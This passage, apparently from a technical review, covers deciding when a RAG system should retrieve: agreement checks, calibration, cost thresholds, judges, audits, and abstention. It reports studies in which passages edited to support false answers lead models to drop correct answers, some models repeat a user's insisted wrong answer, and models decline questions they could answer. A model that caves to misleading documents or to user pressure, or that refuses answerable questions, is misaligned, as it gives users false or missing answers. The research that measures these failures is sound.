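Like the agreement check, VeriFY can miss errors that the model repeats. Altinisik and colleagues kept a training example only if the first answer was right and the two answers were consistent, or if the first answer was wrong and the two were inconsistent. They discarded examples in which the model was wrong both times in the same way, to avoid conflicting training signals, so the model was not trained to doubt its consistent errors.

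The trained models also did worse on unfamiliar questions. The share of Gemma's attempted answers that were right rose from 44% to 56% on HotpotQA and from 78% to 88% on TriviaQA.

Each model family seems to need its own examples. After training on examples generated with Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B declined only 1.5% of questions and answered about 80% of the rest correctly, little better than before training. The experiment doesn't show whether training one model on another's output led the two to give the same wrong answers.

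### Turning agreement into a probability

The agreement check gives a yes or a no, but deciding whether retrieval is worth its cost requires the probability that the direct answer is right. The simplest way to estimate this is to mark a few hundred direct answers as right or wrong, then calculate the percentage that are right when the check finds agreement and when it doesn't. If these are 76% and 30%, for example, they are the calibrated probabilities, at least for questions like those in the sample.

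These probabilities can go straight into the rule for when a search is worth its price. If a wrong answer costs L, a retrieval costs R, and the chance of a right answer is p from memory and r after retrieval, the system should retrieve when

p < r − R/L.

If a wrong answer costs 20 cents, a retrieval costs 2 cents and r is 0.80, the threshold is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. The system should accept the answers that agree, at 0.76, and run a search for the others, at 0.30. If a wrong answer costs $2, the threshold rises to 0.79 and it should search in both cases.

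An uncalibrated score would give the wrong decision in the second case. If the model claimed 90% confidence in its agreed answers, the system would skip the search and save 2 cents, but the chance of a wrong answer would be 4 points higher, at a cost of 8 cents. (The example uses one value of r for simplicity. Questions with agreed answers are easier on average, so a developer should measure r separately for them.)

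Calibration makes no difference, however, if the developer sets the threshold by trial and error. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, used the token probabilities of a direct answer to decide how many passages to retrieve. Calibrating this score reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy for Qwen3-8B from 33 percentage points to 6 on TriviaQA and from 65 to 3 on Natural Questions. It changed no decisions in 50 comparisons, because the calibrated score ranked the answers in the same order and the threshold, which was tuned on earlier questions, shifted to match the new scores. Calibration does matter for a rule like the one above, which compares a probability with a fixed ratio of costs.

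Dong and colleagues also show how much a perfect trigger could gain over the better of always retrieving and never retrieving. The gain equals the rescue rate (the share of answers that retrieval changes from wrong to right) or the harm rate (the share it changes from right to wrong), whichever is smaller. When Qwen3-8B answered TriviaQA questions with five passages from a large Wikipedia index, retrieval rescued 14.7% of answers and harmed 13.2%, so a perfect trigger could have gained 13.2 points. When the passages came from a small pool that usually contained the answer, the harm rate was 3.7%, so a perfect trigger could have gained at most 3.7 points.

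Their actual trigger gained 5.1 points over the simple policies on the Wikipedia index and 1.1 with the pool, when each could read at most two passages per question on average. Time is also an obstacle. On the Wikipedia index, the direct answer took 107 milliseconds, and retrieving and reading one passage took 132, so the trigger would have had to skip 81% of searches to be faster than retrieving one passage every time. The agreement check needs more than a direct answer, so it would have to skip even more searches.

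### Combining agreement with other signals

Adding a second signal, such as token probability, can improve the estimate of whether an agreed answer is right. In PAIRS, an agreed answer had about even odds of being right. If a high token probability independently tripled those odds, the chance of a right answer would rise from 50% to 75%. But the two signals aren't independent, because errors that a model always repeats tend to have high token probabilities too. A developer should therefore estimate the signals' joint effect from answers marked right or wrong, for example with logistic regression, which fits a weight to each signal.

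Kamthan (2026), in *AB-RAG*, set the weights by hand. The system retrieves five passages, answers, and computes

confidence = 0.7 × S1 + 0.05 × S2 + 0.25 × S3.

S1 is the average token probability or, if the service doesn't provide token probabilities, the share of three sampled answers that match the most common one. S2 measures how similar the answer is to the passages. S3 is the variance of the passages' relevance scores, which is high when some passages score much higher than others. If the confidence is below 0.6, the system fetches five more passages, up to three rounds in total. AB-RAG always searches at least once and then decides whether to continue, whereas PAIRS can skip searching altogether.

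The main result comes from Claude Haiku on 200 TriviaQA questions. Of the 139 answers above the threshold, 57.6% were exact matches, and none of the other 61 were. The zero is suspicious because exact match rejected several answers for adding detail, such as "Wichita, Kansas" for "Wichita". If the system also compares the three samples word for word, a wordy answer will tend to get low confidence and be marked wrong, which will make the link between confidence and correctness look stronger than it is.

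With the published weights, the other two signals can't affect the decision when S1 comes from three samples. If two of the three match, S1 contributes 0.47. S2 can add at most 0.05 and S3 at most 0.06, so the total stays below 0.6. If all three match, S1 alone contributes 0.7. The formula therefore reduces to asking whether three answers agree. (Some of the paper's examples have scores, such as 0.83, that these weights can't produce with three samples, so the actual runs may have used different ones.)

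The extra signals may have made the score worse. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.733 on TriviaQA and 0.682 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.776 and 0.769 for S1 alone. Kamthan found that, with Claude Haiku, S2 was worse than guessing, probably because a two-word answer and a long passage are hard to compare by similarity. Designers should test each signal before including it.

### Adding a model as judge

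A system could also ask another model whether an agreed answer is true, and search if the verdict is no. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested six such judges on 9,852 items covering five kinds of error. The judges were gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI's GPT-6 family, and five decision models, which only choose between fixed verdicts and give a probability for each.

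Claims that contradict known facts are the most relevant errors for the agreement check, because the judge has no documents to consult. On these items, gpt-6-sol had a balanced accuracy of 81.6%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of false responses that the judge catches and the share of sound responses that it accepts.

Suppose both rates are 80%, and that half of the agreed answers are wrong, as in PAIRS by exact match. Out of 100 agreed answers, the judge would accept 40 right ones and 10 wrong ones and send the other 50 to search. The accepted answers would be 80% right instead of 50%. This is probably optimistic, because one of the two sets of factual errors consisted of mistakes that GPT-4o had inserted on purpose. A model's unintended errors are likely to be more plausible, and a judge trained on similar text may accept them.

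The judge's confidence is a weak safeguard. Across the five kinds of error, gpt-6-sol gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. If 20% of all verdicts were wrong, the error rate would be about 16% for the confident verdicts and 52% for the rest. Low confidence is therefore a good reason to search, but a system that accepts every confident verdict will miss most of the judge's errors.

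The decision models were less overconfident on the whole. For four of the five, between 10 and 30% of errors had a confidence of at least 0.9, and for the fifth, gpt-6-luna, 47% did. The best decision model at spotting factual contradictions had a balanced accuracy of 78.9% and cost about 0.5% as much as gpt-6-sol. Liu and colleagues raised this accuracy to 82.2% with a cascade, in which the strongest decision model passes the items it is least sure about to a weaker one. The cascade cost at most 3.3% as much as gpt-6-sol. They chose the share of items to pass on using their test items, but choosing it on separate items lowered accuracy by no more than about half a point.

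Combining judges didn't help on every task. On contradictions within a response, the best cascade was no better than its strongest judge. Liu and colleagues also cite work on rubric grading in which adding a second judge helped less because the judges made some of the same errors. Models from different companies therefore can't be assumed to make different mistakes.

### Auditing the questions that skip retrieval

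All these methods estimate whether an answer is right without looking it up. A developer can test the estimate by retrieving anyway for a random sample of the skipped questions. The user still gets the model's answer from memory immediately, and the system runs the search afterwards. Chen and colleagues retrieved documents for every skipped question in PAIRS and found that retrieval would have raised exact match on those questions by only 3 points. In a working system, using a small sample limits the number of extra searches. The sample has to be random because choosing only suspicious-looking answers would leave out the confident errors that the test is meant to find.

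For each sampled question, the developer records whether retrieval rescued the answer, harmed it or made no difference. Qian and colleagues score these outcomes as +1, −1 and 0, and the average is the net benefit of a search. Suppose an audit of 400 questions for which the system skipped retrieval finds 26 rescues and 10 harms. The net benefit is 16/400, or 4 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. If a wrong answer costs 20 cents, a search is worth 0.8 cents on average, so a search that costs 2 cents isn't worthwhile. If a wrong answer costs $2, the same search is worth 8 cents, and the system should retrieve for these questions.

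To calculate the net benefit, a person needs to grade only the questions where the two answers differ, since matching answers are either both right or both wrong. But to estimate how many false answers users receive, they also have to check a sample of the matching answers against a reliable source. Otherwise the audit will miss any error that the retrieved documents repeat.

Automatic grading also introduces errors. Qian and colleagues checked 60 cases in which their grader had found that retrieval made a right answer wrong, and 52 were genuine. In a larger check, a language model confirmed 93.3% of the rescues and 83.8% of the harms, but only 40% of the cases in which an answer narrowly passed or failed the grader's test. A person should grade these close cases.

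A small audit can't reliably choose between policies that perform almost equally well. Dong and colleagues simulated developers who marked 400 questions, then tried to pick the fastest policy that was at most 1 point less accurate than retrieving the best fixed number of passages. When one policy was clearly best, nearly every simulated developer found it. In the hardest case, where several were almost equally good, 56% chose one that lost more than 1 point. Requiring stronger evidence before accepting a faster policy cut this to 10%.

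Qian and colleagues give a formula for a safety margin when a developer sets a threshold to keep searches within a budget:

ε = √(log(2/δ) / (2n)),

where n is the number of questions used to set the threshold and δ is the accepted risk of a larger error. With 1,000 questions and a risk of 5%, ε is 0.043, so a system with a budget of searching for 50% of questions should aim for about 46%. In one of their tests on HotpotQA, the margin lowered the share of questions that used retrieved documents from 51.6% to 46.5%, and accuracy from 33.8% to 32.0%.

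The same formula gives a cautious margin of error for any share measured in an audit, such as the proportion of agreed answers that are wrong. The margin is 6.8 percentage points for 400 questions, and halving it takes 1,600 questions. It holds only while new questions resemble the sampled ones, so a developer needs to repeat the audit when the users, the model or the document collection changes.

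## Overconfidence after documents are retrieved

When the model's direct answer differs from its answer based on self-written context, PAIRS retrieves documents, answers from them and discards the model's earlier output. A system could instead keep the direct answer and compare it with the document-based one. A match should be stronger evidence that the answer is correct than a match between the first two answers, because the documents come from outside the model. Stronger evidence is also needed, because the earlier disagreement suggests that the model's memory is unreliable on these questions.

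### Four possible outcomes

Each of the two answers can be right or wrong, which gives four cases.

| Answer from memory | Answer from documents | Do they match? | What the system can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes, apart from wording | Either the answer is right or both share an error |
| Right | Wrong | No | At least one is wrong, but not which |
| Wrong | Right | No | At least one is wrong, but not which |
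| Wrong | Wrong | Sometimes | A match looks like a right answer, and a mismatch looks as if one of them may be right |

The last case is the most common in PAIRS. On the questions that triggered a search, about 12% of the direct answers and 30% of the document-based answers were right by exact match, so both were wrong on at least 58% of those questions.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Abstain?*, counted all four cases for Qwen2.5-7B, the model that PAIRS uses. On their version of Natural Questions, which includes documents altered to support a false answer, both answers were right on 12.4% of questions, only the memory answer on 11.1%, only the document-based answer on 31.8%, and neither on 44.7%. If g is the chance that two wrong answers match, then

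P(right | agree) = 0.124 / (0.124 + 0.447g).

This is 74% if g is 0.1 and 48% if g is 0.3. With g at 0.1, when there is a mismatch, the documents led to the right answer 38% of the time, memory did 13% of the time, and neither did 48% of the time. A system that has to answer should follow the documents, but it would still be wrong on most of these questions.

The two answers are also less independent than they look. A model given a document can still answer from memory, in which case a match only shows that it gave the same remembered answer twice. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, compared the hidden states of three open-weight models with and without documents. Adding a relevant document changed the final hidden state little. On questions the model could already answer, adding one also raised the probability of the response. Yeh and Li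 conclude that relevant documents mostly confirm knowledge already stored in the model.

On TriviaQA questions that Gemma 3 27B got wrong from memory, a relevant document led it to the right answer 65.2% of the time, so the model clearly used the text. It still answered wrongly 27.8% of the time. A simple precaution is to accept matching answers only if the retrieved text contains the answer, which rules out matches that come from memory alone. This doesn't help when the documents repeat the model's misconception.

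### Why an uncertainty score changes meaning

Token probabilities might show whether to trust the document-based answer. The usual score is perplexity, exp(u), where u is the uncertainty score that *Decide Then Retrieve* uses to trigger retrieval. Here, u is calculated with the retrieved text in the prompt. An answer whose tokens have an average probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and a higher perplexity means the model gave the tokens lower probabilities on average.

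Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, tested how well perplexity detects unsupported answers, using four models with about 4 to 14 billion parameters on HotpotQA and SQuAD. In the main test, they created errors by having a model make one small change to an answer, such as a different name, date or number, and kept the result if a judge model found it unsupported. They also matched supported and unsupported answers by length, so that length couldn't reveal which answers had errors. Perplexity separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91.

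They then gave the models only the top-ranked passage and used judge models to label the unsupported answers that arose naturally. For two combinations of model and question set, the score's AUROC fell far below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. The table shows the AUROC, with the number of unsupported answers out of 100 in brackets.

| Passages retrieved | Gemma 3 4B, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5 14B, SQuAD |
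|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.285 (71) | 0.200 (93) |
| 2 | 0.754 (30) | 0.757 (43) |
| 3 | 0.790 (32) | 0.759 (43) |
| 4 | 0.825 (26) | 0.827 (48) |

An AUROC of 0.2 means that the unsupported answer looked safer than the supported one in four out of five pairs. This happens because perplexity measures how predictable an answer is from everything available to the model, including its memory as well as the passage. Suppose the passage says that a bridge opened in 1921. An answer changed to 1912 conflicts with the passage, so the model gives it a low probability, and the resulting high perplexity makes the edit detectable. Now suppose the passage describes the bridge but omits the year, and the model recalls 1912 and gives it a high probability. The passage neither supports nor contradicts this answer, so its low perplexity reflects only the model's confident memory.

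A system can't fix this by reversing the score, because it would have to know beforehand whether the passage contains the answer.

The samples are small. With one passage, only seven of the 100 Qwen answers were supported, and the 95% interval for its AUROC runs from 0.069 to 0.398. Ansari and Agrahari tested five combinations with one passage and identify only these two as prone to reversal. Some of the unsupported answers were refusals that repeated names from the question, which are easy to predict and do users little harm. A score that fails to detect missing support may still give some information about whether an answer is true.

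Adding a second passage does not always make perplexity a good detector. For Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, the AUROC stayed between 0.62 and 0.66 with two to four passages. On 875 answers from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked unsupported claims, the AUROC averaged only 0.584.

Retrieved documents can also make a model's stated confidence unreliable. *NOVA* (2026) reports that models given both the right passage and contradictory ones were about as confident as with the right passage alone, although their answers were less reliable. Related but unhelpful passages tended to raise confidence. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that ten unhelpful documents made calibration worse than no documents did, but replacing one of the ten with a helpful document made the model very well calibrated. The two results differ on how much noise matters once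 a helpful passage is present, and contradictory passages may well harm calibration more than unhelpful ones.

### Choosing between the answers or declining both

Zhu and colleagues built SABER, which estimates separately whether each answer is right. To train it, they had four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answer about 69,000 questions each, once from memory and once with a document. They marked each answer right if it matched the accepted answer or an alias, which put every question into one of the four cases.

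SABER first records the model's hidden state after the model reads the question alone. The model then writes three chains of reasoning from memory and three from the document. SABER feeds each chain back to the model with a question about whether the reasoning is reliable, and records the hidden states again. Two small neural networks use these hidden states to estimate p_M, the chance that the memory answer is right, and p_D, the chance that the document-based answer is right. The language model needs no training.

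With a threshold of 0.5, SABER returns the document-based answer if p_M is 0.3 and p_D is 0.8. If both are above 0.5, it returns the answer with the higher estimate. If both are below, it replies "I don't know". It can therefore decline to answer even when the two answers match, which a method that only compares their text never does.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with the published rates converted into shares of all questions. The two other methods could also reply "I don't know".

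| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer from the document | 49.1% | 38.0% | 12.9% |
| Prompt to weigh the document against memory | 50.2% | 31.4% | 18.4% |
| SABER | 51.0% | 7.5% | 41.5% |

SABER gave hardly any more correct answers than the prompts did, but it declined most of the questions that the other methods got wrong. When it had to answer every question, it could still improve accuracy by choosing the better source, memory or the document. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B answered 56.7% of questions correctly from memory, 52.9% with the document and 71.2% with SABER, though this test had only 240 questions.

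These results probably overstate how well the method works. The test questions came from the same five collections as the training questions, and the makers of those collections deliberately altered many of the documents. The networks may have learned to recognise that kind of document, and Zhu and colleagues don't report a test on an unfamiliar collection. The method can also take about twice as much computation as ordinary retrieval, since writing six chains of up to 256 tokens uses up to 1,536 units at the rates used earlier.

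### Documents that don't contain the answer

Declining to answer matters most when the search has failed. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a system can apply the test without knowing the right answer. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" is insufficient for a question about where Bob was born. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged 93% of 115 difficult cases when given this definition and one worked example.

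In tests, retrieval made models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this drop is welcome, since the documents often supplied the answer. But when the documents lacked the information needed to answer, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they declined.

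Refusing whenever the context is insufficient would lose many right answers, since strong models often answer correctly anyway. Joren and colleagues therefore fed a logistic regression both a sufficiency label from a smaller model and the answering model's own confidence. This produced a 2 to 10% increase in the share of given answers that were right for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. The sufficiency label didn't help on MuSiQue, where Gemma got few questions right.

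Those models date from 2024, but the problem remains. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) reports on 12 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, that were told to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. They still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient documents, and they refused to answer up to 29.7% of the questions with sufficient documents.

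*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could search a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki, but 300 of the questions concerned features that the wiki documented only later. The correct response to those 300 was to decline to answer, which the models did 17.1% of the time without retrieval and 56.4% of the time after one search. Joren and colleagues found that models refused less often with retrieval, but they counted refusals on all questions, including those that the documents answered. When neither memory nor the documents can answer a question, retrieving pages that lack the fact seems to help a model detect that the answer is missing.

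More searching undid part of this gain. When models were allowed up to two more rounds of searching, they abstained on only 46.4% of the unanswerable questions, while accuracy on the answerable ones rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, but after searching further, it found a page on Magma Cubes and answered from that.

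Some models denied that an item existed when the documents didn't mention it. Qwen3 32B, for example, was asked how many armor points copper horse armor gives. It replied that the item was not recognised and would therefore give 0, but the correct answer is 4. A comparison between the model's memory and the documents could easily fail to catch such a denial, because the item is absent from both.

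Larger models answered more questions correctly, but neither larger nor newer models were reliably better at declining unanswerable questions. Training one small model to decline raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

The search method also affects how often models answer wrongly when the evidence is missing. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed the supporting passages from the collection. With a mix of keyword and similarity search, models declined 76.7% of the questions and answered 12.8% wrongly. With a search based on exact logical conditions, they declined 82.8% and answered 8.3% wrongly. A similarity search always returns something, but a strict search can return nothing, which is a clearer sign that the fact is missing.

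The simplest remedy is to tell the model to decline to answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites a comparison of prompts on small models in which this instruction worked well when evidence was missing but poorly when the evidence was misleading.

### Giving up an answer the model knows

Instructing a model to use only the documents can also prevent a correct answer. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, told Llama 3.1 8B to answer only from the supplied passages and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". When given three true passages on other subjects, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. It was right in 83.7% of runs without passages and in 77.6% with properly retrieved ones. For example, it could name the San Francisco 49ers as a team Colin Kaepernick played for, but it replied "Not enough information" when the search missed that fact.

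The study is small, with 37 distinct questions, and the runs without passages had to use a different prompt. The model was also doing what the instruction asked. Still, if a system drops the direct answer before it searches and the document-based reply is a refusal, it has lost an answer that may have been right.

Yeh and Li found the same behaviour in a larger model. They took TriviaQA questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly from memory and added one document to the prompt. The model declined to answer 97.6% of them when the document was on an unrelated subject. When the document was related but unhelpful, it declined 61.8% and answered 29.7% wrongly. The base version of the model, before post-training, still answered 89.4% correctly with the unrelated document, so the model had the knowledge and post-training had made it less likely to use it. The other two models kept more of their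 correct answers. Gemma regained most of its accuracy when the prompt included a single relevant document among several useless ones.

Misleading documents are worse, because the model replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited one statement in a passage so that it supported a false answer, then tested each of 15 systems on questions it had answered correctly from memory. A strict prompt told the model to trust the documents even if they seemed mistaken, and a soft one let it rely on its own knowledge. The table shows how often the systems adopted the false answer on TriviaQA, averaged over three positions of the edited statement.

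| System | Soft prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 | 8% | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | 26% | 38% |
| Search-R1, a model trained to search | 41% | 50% |

In a separate test of two 8-billion-parameter models on 500 questions, a strict prompt raised the adoption of false answers by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points, with no clear gain in corrected memory errors to offset the harm.

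If the system kept the direct answer, it would detect every one of these replacements, because the direct answer and the document-based answer differ. It would also flag every useful correction, so it would need something like SABER's estimates to tell the two apart.

### Whether search agents correct their own errors

A search agent is a model that can run several searches and open pages before it answers. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested whether an agent will abandon a wrong answer it has already given. They used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult multi-hop questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Four open-weight models first answered each question from memory. When a model was wrong, the researchers put its answer back into the conversation, either as its own earlier statement or as a claim by the user,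 and asked the question again.

In the main experiment, the researchers chose the passages instead of letting the models search, and they used the same passages with and without the earlier error. The experiment covered 709 questions and 26,665 combinations of model, question, evidence and wording. The next table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the passages contained the right answer.

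| Model | Model had said "The answer is ..." | User insisted on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss 120B | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | −16.1 | −32.9 |

Three of the four models could drop their own earlier answer with almost no loss. When the user insisted, gpt-oss declined more often than it gave in. This may be partly because the user also asked the model to confirm the claim, and a model that finds no confirmation may report that.

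Results were much worse with passages that were on topic but lacked the answer. Across the four models, 81.8% of the answers given repeated the earlier error if the model had stated it confidently, and 58.6% did if it had hedged. If a system leaves the direct answer in the prompt when it asks for a document-based one, the two will often match for reasons unrelated to the documents. A system that compares them should therefore keep the direct answer out of the prompt, as PAIRS does.

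Pagadala and colleagues then let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search on their own. When each search returned 20 results instead of five, the share of answer-bearing documents found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to 6.0. This was partly because the agents often didn't open the documents they found. In a smaller test with 25 or 26 questions per model, the researchers placed a page with the answer at the top of the first results, but the agents opened a decisive source in only 36 to 46% of runs.

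Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt worked far better. Compared with a neutral passage, it raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. Nemotron gained less largely because it kept searching. In 19 of 51 runs, it used all 20 rounds and returned no answer, even though the passage was in its prompt from the start. With the same passages and no search tools, it answered correctly 89% of the time.
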